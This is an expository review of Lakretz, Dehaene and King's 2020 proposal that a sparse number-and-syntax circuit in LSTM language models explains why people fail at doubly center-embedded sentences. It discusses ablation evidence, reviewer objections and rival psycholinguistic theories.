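# Lakretz, Dehaene and King on why people fail at nested sentences

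## Nested sentences and the question the paper asks

Center-embedding means placing a clause inside another clause, between its subject and its verb. People manage it once without much trouble. When they have to do it twice most of them lose the thread, and linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about why. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, offered an explanation that came out of work on artificial neural networks. They set out the problem with three sentences:

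1. The dog that the cat chased ran away.
2. The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.
3. The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away.

Sentence 1 contains one nested clause, "the cat chased". It reads a little slowly but is understandable. Sentence 2 is doubly center-embedded, meaning that a further clause, "the mouse bit", sits inside the nested one. Few readers can say afterwards who chased whom. Sentence 3 reports the same bite, chase and escape using the same twelve words in a different order, and it is easy to understand.

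The sentences differ in whether other nouns come between each verb and its subject. The link between a verb and its subject is a long-range dependency if at least one other noun separates them, and a short-range dependency otherwise.

| Sentence | Subject and verb | Nouns in between | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog – ran | cat | long-range |
| 1 | cat – chased | none | short-range |
| 2 | dog – ran (outer) | cat, mouse | long-range |
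| 2 | cat – chased (middle) | mouse | long-range |
| 2 | mouse – bit (inner) | none | short-range |
| 3 | mouse – bit | none | short-range |
| 3 | cat – chased | none | short-range |
| 3 | dog – ran | none | short-range |

Only the doubly center-embedded sentence has one long-range dependency inside another. A reader has to start waiting for the cat's verb while still waiting for the dog's.

The comparison with the un-nested version is imperfect. In a report that the journal published with the paper, an anonymous reviewer pointed out that sentence 2 is about the dog and sentence 3 is about the mouse. A reader must also keep three animals in mind at once for sentence 2, but two may be enough for sentence 3. Lakretz and colleagues accordingly wrote of "a highly related meaning" rather than the same meaning.

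### Why the failure is a puzzle

English lets a noun take a relative clause, as in "the dog that the cat chased". The noun inside that clause can take one too, as in "the cat that the mouse bit", and the rule sets no limit on how often this can happen. In the handbook chapter *Processing embedded clauses*, Moulton recounts how Noam Chomsky used such sentences to distinguish competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they manage to do with it in real time. On that view, a doubly center-embedded sentence, which has one relative clause inside another, is grammatical even though people cannot process it.

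Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, give reasons to doubt that the grammar forbids a second nesting. The difficulty grows gradually with each level of nesting and can ease when a pronoun replaces the innermost noun, whereas a string that breaks a rule, such as "John ate apple the", is just unacceptable. Most people can make sense of "The horse raced past the barn fell" once someone tells them it means that the horse somebody raced past the barn fell. With double center-embedding, according to Moulton, even a trained linguist who knows the intended structure typically fails to put the sentence together.

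So the reader runs out of some resource, which most accounts place in working memory, the store that keeps information available for a few seconds while a person uses it. A full explanation of the failure would also have to specify what working memory has too little of, and why the shortage appears at the second nested clause rather than the fifth.

People also hardly ever produce such sentences. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analyzed 119 genuine cases of multiple center-embedding from seven European languages, including English, Finnish and Latin. Writing had at most three levels, and speech had practically no multiple center-embedding. None of the cases had the pattern of sentence 2, where each of the first two nouns is the object of a nested verb (the cat chased the dog, the mouse bit the cat). Writers do sometimes nest twice, but with other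 combinations of clauses. Lakretz, Dehaene and King describe a breakdown after one level specifically for relative clauses inside relative clauses.

Karlsson concludes that unrestricted nesting is not a central design feature of language in use, and that multiple center-embedding arrived with writing. If he is right, it is somewhat less surprising that people fail at these sentences, since they almost never use them. But the rarity of these sentences does not show whether speakers avoid them because nobody understands them, or listeners fail to understand them because they have met so few.

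### How researchers measure the difficulty

The most direct method is to ask a question afterwards. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, showed native English speakers sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", one word at a time for half a second each. Each participant read a single test sentence and then had five seconds to answer a question such as "Who did the student like?" They answered 32.3% of the questions on doubly center-embedded sentences correctly. The test was harsh, because participants could not reread the sentence and late answers counted as wrong. The question was also about the object of the innermost verb, so the result does not show which of the three subject-verb links the readers had lost.

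Reading times show where in a sentence readers have difficulty. Experimenters track readers' eyes or have them press a key to see each word, assuming that a word takes longer to read when it is harder to fit into the sentence. Readers spend longer on "chased" in "The dog that the cat chased ran away" than in "The dog that chased the cat ran away". In the data that Lakretz, Dehaene and King reproduce for this kind of contrast, reading times at the main verb hardly differ between the two types of sentence. Moulton reports that several methods show processing collapsing at the middle verb when a sentence has two nested clauses. If unfinished clauses simply piled up until memory overflowed, the trouble should start earlier, while readers are still taking in the nouns.

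The most important measure in the 2020 paper is the agreement error, a failure of number agreement. Number agreement means that a subject and its verb are both singular or both plural. In "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the subject "keys" is plural, but the verb is singular because of the singular noun "cabinet". A noun that can cause this error is called an attractor.

Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, provoked such errors in the laboratory. Forty students heard sentence beginnings such as "The key to the cabinets", repeated them as fast as they could and added an ending. In 1,280 responses they made 63 agreement errors. Fifty of these followed a singular subject with a plural attractor and only seven followed the reverse, so the "keys ... is" sentence that Lakretz, Dehaene and King quote belongs to the rarer kind. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence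 Processing* (2026) reports the same imbalance in reading times, which show attraction when the subject is singular but not when it is plural. Bock and Miller also lengthened some of the beginnings with adjectives ("the ornate Victorian cabinets"). This made no reliable difference, so the errors seem to come from the competing noun and to depend little on the distance between subject and verb.

Agreement errors are easy to count, but they capture only part of the problem. The verbs in the dog, cat and mouse sentence are all in the past tense and have the same form in singular and plural, so a reader can misunderstand the sentence completely without making an agreement error. To test agreement, an experimenter has to rewrite it, for instance as "The dog that the cats that the mouse bites chase runs away". Someone who accepts "chases" there has lost track of the number of "cats". It is debatable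 whether the same loss explains why people cannot tell who chased whom.

### Language models and their units

Lakretz and his coauthors studied the question using language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It has no built-in definition of a subject or a plural and has to learn such regularities from its training text. Researchers can still give it the agreement test, in which the model passes an item if it assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". Ziv and colleagues caution that probability and correctness differ, since "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a likely mistake and a doubly center-embedded sentence is correct but unlikely. The agreement test avoids some of this problem because it compares two verb forms that follow the same words.

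The models behind the 2020 paper were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries forward only the activity of its units, or artificial neurons. To assign "are" a higher probability than "is" after "cabinet", it must retain some trace of the plural in "keys" in those units over the next three words.

Each unit has a stored value and three gates, and at every word the network sets each gate somewhere between 0 and 1. The stored value then changes by a simple rule:

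new value = (forget gate × old value) + (input gate × candidate value)

The candidate value comes from the current word and the network's previous state. The output gate controls how much of the stored value reaches the rest of the network. A unit keeps its stored value, however many words follow, as long as its forget gate is at 1 and its input gate is at 0. When those settings are reversed, it replaces the stored value with the candidate value. A single unit can therefore hold "plural" from the subject to the verb if its gates change at the right moments.

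Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, searched for such units in a 1,300-unit network that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. They mainly used ablation, setting each unit's activity to zero in turn and rerunning the agreement tests. If accuracy fell to around chance, the network had depended on that unit. The search led to a circuit of three units for long-range agreement.

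Much of the method's appeal is that researchers can switch off a network's units one by one, which they can't do with a human reader's neurons. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, compare the network to an animal model in biology, a different system whose solution to a task might hint at ours. The choice of network matters, though. Amouyal and colleagues found that GPT-5, a far larger and more recent model, scored 98% on the questions that people answered correctly 32.3% of the time. Language models don't have to fail where people fail, so the 2020 argument depends on how LSTMs in particular come to do so.

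### What kind of paper it is

Lakretz and Dehaene worked at NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging center near Paris. Dehaene was also at the Collège de France, and King was at the École Normale Supérieure. Their paper came out on 16 April 2020 in a special issue of the journal *Entropy* on the limits of working memory. Lakretz guest-edited the issue with Alessandro Treves, who studies neural computation. In their call for papers, *What Limits Working Memory Performance?*, they asked whether information theory could supply a general account of working memory, and how tightly cortical circuitry would constrain it.

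The paper is a review that also proposes a hypothesis. It reports no new experiment on people and relies almost entirely on results from other studies, several by the same group. After surveying the rival psychological theories, the authors propose that a network that learns to predict words has very few specialized units that carry grammatical information from a subject past other nouns to its verb, and that once the outer dependency occupies them, none are left for the middle one. A similarly small mechanism in the human brain would explain why people fail at doubly center-embedded sentences.

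The second of the two anonymous reviewers found the idea exciting but objected to its presentation. The authors had submitted the manuscript as an opinion piece, yet it made what the reviewer called "a big-time empirical claim" with no new data or analyses to support it. The reviewer wrote that they would have recommended funding it as a grant proposal, but that a paper should either test the competing theories against one another or be framed as a position paper, with more caution about its main claim. The reviewer also doubted that units for singular and plural could explain so much, because the difficulty with these sentences seems to go well beyond choosing the right verb form.

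The authors revised the text without adding such a test. In the second round, the reviewer accepted that small changes in wording had made the paper's purpose clear, and was happy to see it published. The reviewer still urged the authors to tone it down in places, since they had not shown that neural networks are good models of human cognition, only why they might be. In the published version, Lakretz and colleagues call language models "toy models" of the brain, describe the empirical evidence as preliminary, and acknowledge that everything they present concerns grammatical agreement. The tone is still bolder in places. They write that the small size of the circuit provides "a mechanistic explanation for capacity limitation in syntactic processing", without specifying whether they mean processing in a network or in a person.

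## From three units to a capacity limit

In their 2020 paper, Lakretz and colleagues use a circuit in one artificial network to argue for a claim about the human brain. They could draw on detailed measurements of that circuit, but the rest of their argument is inference, and the journal's reviewers and later experiments gave reasons to question most of it.

### The circuit in the English network

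The network has two layers of 650 units each. In their 2019 study, Lakretz and colleagues found the whole circuit in the upper layer. It consists of two long-range number units, 776 for plural subjects and 988 for singular ones, and syntax unit 1150. Two equations govern every unit at each word t:

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(Cₜ)

The first is the storage rule from the previous section, where C is the stored value, f and i are the forget and input gates, and C̃ is the candidate value. The second gives h, the activity the unit passes to the rest of the network. It depends on the output gate o and on tanh, which squeezes the stored value into the range from −1 to 1.

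Suppose the network reads "the boys near the car" and has to choose between "greet" and "greets". At "boys", the forget gate of unit 776 is close to 0, which clears the unit's previous value. Its input gate opens and lets in a negative value, which in this unit stands for "plural". At "near", the forget gate rises towards 1 and the input gate starts to close. The input gate does not close completely until the next word, perhaps because the subject might turn out to be a compound such as "boy scouts", where the second noun carries the number.

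By "car" the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the first equation reduces to Cₜ ≈ Cₜ₋₁ and the singular noun barely changes the unit's cell state. The output gate also opens, because the next word to predict is the verb. Unit 776's activity is negative, and so are its connections to plural verb forms, so their product is positive and makes "greet" more probable. Unit 988 stays almost inactive throughout, because its input gate opens only for singular subjects.

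Unit 1150 controls when the two number units can update. Its activity stays positive from the subject to the verb, even when two other nouns and two other verbs come in between, and then drops abruptly. It has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally strong negative ones to their input gates, so while it is active, both units keep what they have stored and store nothing new. Once its activity turns negative at the verb, they can store the number of another subject.

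The ablations show how much the network depends on the two number units. Chance is 50%.

| Sentences | Intact network | Ablated unit | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boys near the car" | 92.0% | 776 | 48.0% |
| "the boy near the cars" | 87.2% | 988 | 54.2% |
| "the boys near the cars" | 99.0% | 776 | 78.3% |
| Mixed sentences from real texts | 93.9% | 776 | 75.3% |

No other unit had a comparable effect. The damage was smaller when no noun stood between subject and verb. Removing the unit for the subject's number lowered accuracy to around 80% in sentences like "the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy", and made little difference in shorter ones such as "the boy probably greets the guy". Lakretz and colleagues traced this to short-range number units and identified ten of them in the upper layer. These also favor the matching verb form, but they switch as soon as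 a noun of the other number arrives. The long-range units almost always held the right number even when the network got the verb wrong, and the researchers suspected interference from the short-range units.

The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct. Ablating it alone did not reduce accuracy to chance. The researchers also removed a group of syntax units whose activity predicted how many phrases were still open at each word. This did more damage to agreement across an attractor than removing random groups of the same size, but for sentences like "the boys near the car greet" the difference was borderline (p = 0.052). The case for unit 1150 in particular rests on its activity and connections.

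De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, objected to the ablation method. Setting a unit to zero may not switch off its function, since zero may be a meaningful value for that unit. Ablating units one at a time also misses groups of units that work together, and nobody can try all the combinations in a network of 1,300 units. They used a program to search the same English network for the smallest set of units, and the values to give them, that would turn a singular verb prediction into a plural one or the reverse. It needed 3.3 units on average and succeeded in 99.3% of cases. The search picked unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. It also picked two units that the 2019 study had missed, 79 and 498, in every run. So the original list was incomplete, but the network does seem to handle grammatical number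 with a handful of units.

The result also holds beyond one network and one language. In their study of nested dependencies, Lakretz and colleagues examined 20 Italian LSTMs, identical except for their random starting values. They ranked each model's units by how much damage ablating them did, then removed the top one, the top two and so on. For a plural subject with a singular attractor, every model fell to chance after fewer than four ablations, and average accuracy did so after two. With more units gone, accuracy sank to around 10%, because the models had begun to predict singular verbs almost regardless of the subject. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit stored number as described for English, though in seven of them one unit covered both singular and plural. The researchers did not look for syntax units in Italian, so the replication covers only the storage part of the circuit.

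### One dependency at a time

The doubly center-embedded sentence from the beginning has only singular nouns, so the problem is easier to follow with plural cats: "The dog that the cats that the mouse bites chase runs away."

At "dog", unit 988 stores "singular", and unit 1150 becomes active and keeps the input gates of both number units closed. The gates are still closed at "cats", because the dog's verb has not come yet, so only the short-range units register the plural. At "mouse" the short-range units switch to "singular", and the number of "cats" is lost. They can still provide the right number for "bites", which agrees with "mouse". Next comes the plural "chase", but the circuit still holds "singular" from "dog" and the short-range units hold "singular" from "mouse", so the network should give "chases" a higher probability than "chase". It should have less trouble with "runs", since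 the circuit has kept the dog's number all along.

The middle dependency fails, and this failure is the capacity limit. Lakretz and colleagues derived this from how the units behave in simpler sentences, and they do not report testing the English network on a doubly center-embedded sentence.

Unit 776 cannot store the number of "the cats" while unit 988 is storing the number of "the dog". Unit 1150, the syntax unit, controls the gates of both number units, and the two also inhibit each other. Even if both could be active, the network would still need a way to match each number to its verb. The syntax unit is therefore the bottleneck, and in their summary table Lakretz and colleagues name "specialized syntax units" as the limiting resource. This is awkward for the argument, because the syntax unit has the weakest ablation evidence in the circuit.

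Recordings from the best-studied Italian network fit the account. Lakretz and colleagues compared nested dependencies with successive ones, as in "The boy says that the woman knows the dog", where the first subject's verb comes before the second subject. In successive sentences, the main number unit returned to its resting level after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number. In nested sentences, it kept the outer subject's number through the embedded subject and verb.

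The English network fits the derivation less well. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of the network on sentences with one nested clause and a short-range dependency inside it. The network made more errors on the main verb than on the embedded verb, and its main-verb error rate was above 20%. The circuit should have been free to carry the outer subject's number to the main verb, so it protects that number less reliably than the derivation assumes.

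According to a bracketed qualification in the 2020 paper, a single unit may be able to store several grammatical numbers at once, which changes the argument quite a lot. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, observed this in a network trained on an artificial language, where one unit held the numbers of three nouns at different scales, in a pattern they call "fractal-like".

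In an invented example of how this could work, the latest noun raises the unit's activity by 1 if it is singular and lowers it by 1 if it is plural. The noun before it has the same effect but by 0.3, and the noun before that by 0.1. An activity of 1.2 can then only mean that the nouns were, in reading order, plural, singular and singular (−0.1 + 0.3 + 1). Three singular nouns would give 1.4. If noise raises 1.2 to 1.35, the nearest match is 1.4, so the first noun is misread as singular, while the other two are still read correctly.

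Lakretz and colleagues reply that noise of this kind still limits the depth of nesting, because earlier nouns leave smaller and smaller differences. That is reasonable, but it replaces a fixed limit of one dependency with a gradual limit that depends on the amount of noise, which they don't quantify. This is hard to reconcile with the "precise capacity-limit predictions" they promise in the abstract. The two limits also seem to affect different dependencies. An occupied circuit loses the middle one, whereas noise should first affect the outer one, because its subject is the earliest noun.

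### Rare sentences and spare units

Lakretz and colleagues use the training text to explain why a network with 1,300 units uses so few for this task. Long-range dependencies nested inside one another are rare in that text, so a mechanism that handles one at a time is good enough for nearly every sentence. They conclude that a larger network would have the same limit, because the extra units would be general and the network is short of specialized ones. As support, they mention that networks of different sizes all developed a similar mechanism. The artificial-language study they seem to have in mind is weak support, because its networks had at most four layers of 32 units and the ablation results come from just one of them.

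The second reviewer asked whether the network has to be so sparse, or whether it never had to learn anything better. The reviewer also asked whether a model could be trained to have redundant long-range units, and whether it would then handle these sentences. The revised paper answers part of this in a new section on artificial languages. Networks trained on deeper nesting handled deeper nesting, but not sentences that went beyond what they had seen, so the limit does change with the training data. But in the network the researchers analyzed, much of the extra capacity came from that one unit with its several numbers, and they did not find the redundant units the reviewer had asked about.

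In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues reject the explanation from rarity. A sparse mechanism had also emerged in training on an artificial language full of deep nesting, and they take this to suggest that sparsity "is not due to the rare occurrence of deep nested structures" in natural language. They speculate that the gates are responsible. An LSTM's gate acts directly on the stored value of one unit, so a simple feature like number is easiest to control if it sits in a single unit. The two explanations could both be right if the training data determines how many dependencies a network can keep open and the gates determine how few units it uses to do so, but then the small number of units would no longer explain the limit.

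The claim about larger networks had stronger support in 2021 than it does now. Lakretz and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer language model. A transformer can use all the earlier words at every step, so it does not have to carry everything forward in a fixed set of units. Size alone did not help, as all four models fell below chance on the embedded verb when a plural outer subject came before a singular embedded subject and a plural attractor, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". But the researchers did not know how transformers handle agreement, so the failure may have had a different cause from the one in LSTMs.

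Later models do much better. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a large model, first given two example sentences, outperformed people on almost all nested agreement structures. Together with GPT-5's score of 98% on doubly center-embedded sentences, this result shows that the limit belongs at most to LSTMs and some early transformers, not to networks that learn to predict words in general.

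Transformers can also rely on few components, with no obvious risk of running out of them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes agreement in Pythia-1b, a transformer with about a billion parameters. One attention head, a component that copies information from earlier words, brings the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and a few neurons there make particular verb forms more or less likely. In principle, such a head can retrieve the number again for each new verb, whereas an LSTM unit has to hold it until the verb arrives.

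Other current models seem to spread agreement across more units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the 0.5% of units most responsive to agreement lowered performance by an average of 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. In the English LSTM, 0.5% would be six or seven units, and performance collapsed after removing just one. The tests differ, since the LSTM collapsed only when an attractor was present, but a network does not have to depend on two or three units for agreement.

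### From units to neurons

Extending the explanation from the network to the brain led to a dispute over the word "sparse". In neuroscience, sparse coding usually means that a small percentage of neurons respond to any given thing, and the first reviewer pointed out that this is more than one neuron. Neuroscientists proposed sparse coding partly as an improvement on the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one thing, such as one's grandmother. However, the network has a single syntax unit. The explanation seemed to depend on there being only one, and nobody would want to claim that a human brain follows sentence structure with one neuron.

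The reviewer suggested that if many neurons in the brain do the syntax unit's job, the limit must come from the fact that they all code the same dependency. A thousand units could have the same limit as one if they always acted together. On this reading, the small number of units does not explain why the circuit can handle few dependencies, and the reviewer asked the authors to avoid suggesting that it does. The published table still includes the disputed inference that the circuit "is sparse and can therefore process only a limited number" of dependencies.

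In a note, Lakretz and colleagues estimated what a unit might correspond to in the brain. The network has several orders of magnitude fewer units than the brain has neurons. A unit's activity is also best understood as a firing rate, which in the brain would involve many neurons responding to the same feature. One unit could therefore stand for more than a million neurons, and they reject the grandmother-cell interpretation. This is more cautious than the 2019 study, in which Lakretz and colleagues called the two number units "grandmother" cells, although they defined the term so that it could also cover a set of neurons.

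The note makes the theory more biologically plausible but concedes the reviewer's main point. By its conversion, the three-unit circuit would correspond to at least three million neurons. With that many neurons, some could in principle follow the dog while others followed the cats. The theory has to explain why they don't, and the small number of units in the network can't be the reason.

Results from the Italian network hint that the reviewer was right. Lakretz and colleagues found that during nested sentences, its second most important number unit also stored the number of the outer subject, though less reliably, so the network's second long-range unit duplicated the first.

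## How the account compares with psycholinguistic theories

Psychologists had several explanations for why people fail at nested sentences before anyone studied the inner workings of a language model. In each explanation, a different resource runs out. All of them predict that "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away" is hard, but they differ on which verb should cause the trouble and which similar sentences should be easier.

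### The distance between words

In 1998, Edward Gibson proposed the Dependency Locality Theory, according to which connecting two words takes more effort the further apart they are. Gibson (2025), in *Syntax*, still attributes many effects in reading and brain activity to this effort.

The theory measures distance in discourse referents, the things and events that a sentence introduces. Each noun counts as one, and so does each tensed verb. The integration cost of a link is the number of new referents after the earlier word, up to and including the current one. From "cat" to "chased", these are "mouse", "bit" and "chased", so the link costs 3. A verb also has to connect to its object if the object came earlier, as "dog" did for "chased". Lakretz and colleagues work out the costs for all three verbs:

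| Verb | Link to subject | Link to object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bit | mouse: 1 | cat: 2 | 3 |
| chased | cat: 3 | dog: 4 | 7 |
| ran | dog: 5 | none | 5 |

By the same count, no verb in "The dog that the cat chased ran away" needs more than 3 units of energy. The theory assumes that readers have limited energy for each word, so a verb that needs 7 units slows them down severely or makes them fail. It therefore predicts a breakdown at the middle verb, as the circuit account does. The two accounts differ on the final verb, "ran", which needs the second most energy in this theory but which the circuit should handle fairly reliably.

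The peak at "chased" depends on counting objects as well as subjects. If only subjects were counted, the integration costs would be 1, 3 and 5, and the last verb would be the hardest. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox, 2026) places the theory's integration peak at the last verb, so the theory's agreement with the circuit account is less certain than the table suggests.

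The theory also includes a storage cost, the number of elements the reader still needs to complete the sentence. At "mouse" there are five: three verbs and the two empty positions where the objects of "bit" and "chased" would normally stand. Storage and integration draw on the same energy, so waiting for five elements leaves less for connecting words. Lakretz and colleagues mention storage but calculate only integration, and this omission matters when comparing the theory with evidence from German.

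### The similarity between nouns

Lewis and Vasishth (2005), in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval*, built their theory on ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thought. In their model, readers spend no effort on keeping earlier words ready. The words and phrases decay in memory, and each new verb triggers a search for whatever it belongs with. The search uses cues, such as "a clause that is waiting for its verb", and a cue gets weaker as more items match it:

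strength of cue = S − ln(number of matching items)

Lewis and Vasishth set S to 1.5. A cue's strength is then 1.5 if one item matches it, 0.81 if two do and 0.40 if three do. Weaker cues make retrieval slower and more likely to return the wrong item.

When the model reaches "chased", the dog's clause and the cat's clause both still need a verb. They are the same kind of clause with the same kind of subject, so only their order distinguishes them. The model has no record of order, except that recent items tend to be more active. With a little random noise, it may retrieve the dog's clause instead of the cat's and treat "chased" as the dog's verb, which leaves "ran" with nothing to attach to.

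In retrieval theory, then, the difficulty comes from a shortage of cues that tell the nouns apart. As in the circuit account, "dog" interferes with "cat" at the middle verb, "chased". However, the circuit has to stay active from "dog" to "ran" to keep the outer subject in memory, whereas in retrieval theory that subject fades and has to be retrieved. In retrieval theory, an error at "chased" can also cause an error at "ran", but the circuit should prevent this.

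### The probability of the structure

Expectation-based theories start from how well a reader can predict the next word. They measure difficulty as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log p(word | previous words)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word that was certain to come has a surprisal of 0.

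Lakretz and colleagues illustrate the surprisal of nested clauses with a toy grammar in which a subject is followed by a nested clause with probability 0.1. The grammar leaves out "that", so a second "the" after "The dog" can only mean that a nested clause has started. This second "the" has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of about 3.3 bits. In "The dog the cat the mouse bit chased ran away", the third "the" adds another 3.3 bits. Lakretz and colleagues describe probability as the limited resource, because common structures use up most of it and leave little for rare ones.

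The calculation explains why the sentence is hard but puts the difficulty in the wrong place. It predicts both difficulties on the way into the nested clauses. After three nouns the grammar requires three verbs, so "chased" and "ran" should come as little surprise. Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022) make the same objection in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, arguing that a reader who remembered the beginning perfectly would expect exactly the verbs that cause trouble. More generally, according to *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (2026), surprisal from large language models predicts reading times in many languages but underestimates the difficulty when a sentence turns out to have an unexpected structure.

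### Dimensions and registers

Two older proposals have more in common with the circuit. In 1990 Paul Smolensky showed how a network could represent a sentence as a pattern of activity. The network multiplies each number in a word's list by each number in a list for the word's role, an operation called the tensor product. Suppose a word takes 10 numbers and a role takes 3. "Dog" as the subject of the sentence then needs 10 × 3 = 30 numbers. "Cat", as the subject of a clause inside that subject, needs 10 × 3 × 3 = 90, and "mouse", one level further down, needs 270. The number needed grows exponentially with depth, so a brain with a fixed number of neurons must eventually run out.

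More neurons would help in Smolensky's theory, but Lakretz and colleagues expect no such benefit for their network, since the extra units would not join the circuit. They also criticize theories of this type for failing to predict which sentences people find hard, because the theories specify neither a grammar nor a way of parsing (working out a sentence's structure). Yet they consider it a strength of their own account that it specifies neither. The difference must be that their network learns from text, which gives it a basis for predictions.

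The closest earlier theory is the augmented transition network, a parsing program that William Woods described in 1970 and psychologists later used as a model of readers. When the program reached a noun before its verb, it stored a pointer to the noun in a register called HOLD and retrieved it at the verb. If HOLD has room for only one pointer, "dog" fills it and there is no room for "cat". The syntax unit behaves much like this register, switching on at the subject and off at the verb. A reviewer of Lakretz and colleagues' paper pointed out the resemblance, and the published version acknowledges it. The circuit also offers an origin for the limit, since the network developed the circuit through training, whereas Woods's successors had to decide how much HOLD could contain.

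### Readable sentences with several open dependencies

Psychologists became dissatisfied with theories that assume a small, fixed memory store because people can read some sentences that keep as many dependencies open as the dog, cat and mouse sentence.

One kind puts a relative clause inside a complement clause, the type of clause that follows "the fact" and states what the fact is:

"The fact that the clerk who the boss hired stole money worried the owner."

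The outer dependency is fact–worried, the middle one is clerk–stole and the inner one is boss–hired. Other nouns come between the words in the first two pairs, as in dog–ran and cat–chased. A circuit that handles one long-range dependency at a time should therefore keep the grammatical number of "fact" and lose that of "clerk". But people find a relative clause inside a complement clause easier than a relative clause inside another relative clause. They also find it easier than a complement clause inside a relative clause, as in "The owner who the fact that the clerk stole money worried called the police".

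The Dependency Locality Theory predicts this correctly. "Stole" has no object earlier in the sentence, so by the count above it scores only 3, and the highest score is 6, at "worried". In the reverse arrangement, "worried" has to be linked to both "fact" and "owner" and scores 9.

Retrieval theory explains the same difference through cues. A relative clause has a gap where a noun is missing ("who the boss hired ___") and a complement clause doesn't. This difference helps match a verb to the right clause. Lewis and Vasishth ran their model 100 times on each of six types of double center-embedding. It failed far more often on relative clauses inside relative clauses than on the easier types, and it made some errors on the reverse arrangement. Its ranking of the types largely matched people's acceptability ratings, except that it failed more often on one complement clause inside another than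 the ratings would suggest.

A doubly center-embedded sentence can also become acceptable when its innermost subject is a pronoun, as in "The dog that the cat that I fed chased ran away" (Warren and Gibson, 2002). Lakretz and colleagues treat this as evidence for retrieval theory, in which a pronoun interferes less because it is unlike the other nouns, and as evidence against the Dependency Locality Theory. They are wrong about the locality theory. It counts only new referents, and "I" is not new, so the difficulty scores it assigns to the three verbs fall from 3, 7 and 5 to 2, 5 and 4.

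A one-slot circuit predicts neither effect, because the first subject fills it whatever type of clause or noun comes next. Lakretz and colleagues concede that their networks "do not predict a variation of processing difficulty" of this sort for sentences with two long-range dependencies. They reply that such variation can still arise in a network, and give a new comparison as an example. The English LSTM's error rate was 22% higher on "The boy that the mother likes is smiling" than on "The boy that she likes is smiling", which shows that the network is sensitive to pronouns. But both sentences have only one nested clause, and "mother" and "she" are right next to their verb, so nothing competes with "boy" for the circuit. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a pronoun would let the network handle the middle dependency correctly, which Lakretz and colleagues say needs further research.

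German subordinate clauses can end in a cluster of verbs, so researchers can use them to separate the number of open dependencies from the depth of nesting. Bader (2018), in *The Limited Role of Number of Nested Syntactic Dependencies*, asked 64 students to rate sentences from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 7 (totally acceptable). He counted every link between a verb and one of its nouns, not only links to subjects.

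| German clause | Nested dependencies | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| "dass Moritz den Gärtner den Kunden warten lassen sah" (that Moritz saw the gardener letting the customer wait) | 3, in one cluster of three verbs | 3.8 |
| "dass Moritz den Gärtner, der den Kunden warten ließ, arbeiten sah" (that Moritz saw the gardener who let the customer wait working) | 4, in two clusters of two verbs | 5.9 |

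The clause with more open dependencies was much more acceptable. It was as acceptable as a control version that had the relative clause moved to the end and scored 5.6. Bader concludes that the number of nested dependencies predicts difficulty poorly, and that clusters of three verbs are hard for other reasons.

This tests the circuit less directly than it seems to, since only two of the four dependencies involve number agreement: "Moritz" with "sah", and the relative pronoun "der" with "ließ". Both cross another noun, so the circuit should still be able to carry only one of them. But all the nouns are singular, and a reader could lose track of a number without rating the sentence any lower. The form "den" also shows that the gardener and the customer are not subjects, a clue that English nouns do not provide.

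Bader's other experiments bear on the locality theory. In one, 40 students preferred sentences with one level of nesting and a higher integration cost (5.3) to sentences with two levels and a lower integration cost (4.6). The second type required them to wait for three verbs at once instead of two, so storage seems to matter more than integration, which is the part of the theory that Lakretz and colleagues calculate. In another, even sentences with three levels of center-embedding scored 4.1, near the middle of the scale, and 4.8 when pronouns replaced two of the nouns. Bader argues that such a gradual decline does not fit a memory with a small, fixed number of places. Ratings can overstate comprehension, because people sometimes accept sentences they have not understood. Still, a circuit with a single place needs an additional mechanism to produce a gradual decline.

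### The claim to assume no grammar

Lakretz and colleagues argue that their account needs fewer assumptions than its rivals, not that it covers more sentences. In their summary table, most of the older psychological theories are listed with a particular grammar, and some with a particular way of parsing. Neural language models are listed with "None" for both.

The reviewer objected to an earlier wording of this claim because, although Lakretz and colleagues had not specified a grammar or a parser, the trained network might well have developed something equivalent. The reviewer suggested saying that they made no a priori assumptions about the form of either, and they used almost exactly that wording in the published abstract. In the conclusion, they go further and call the model "assumption free" with respect to grammar, parsing and specific resource limits.

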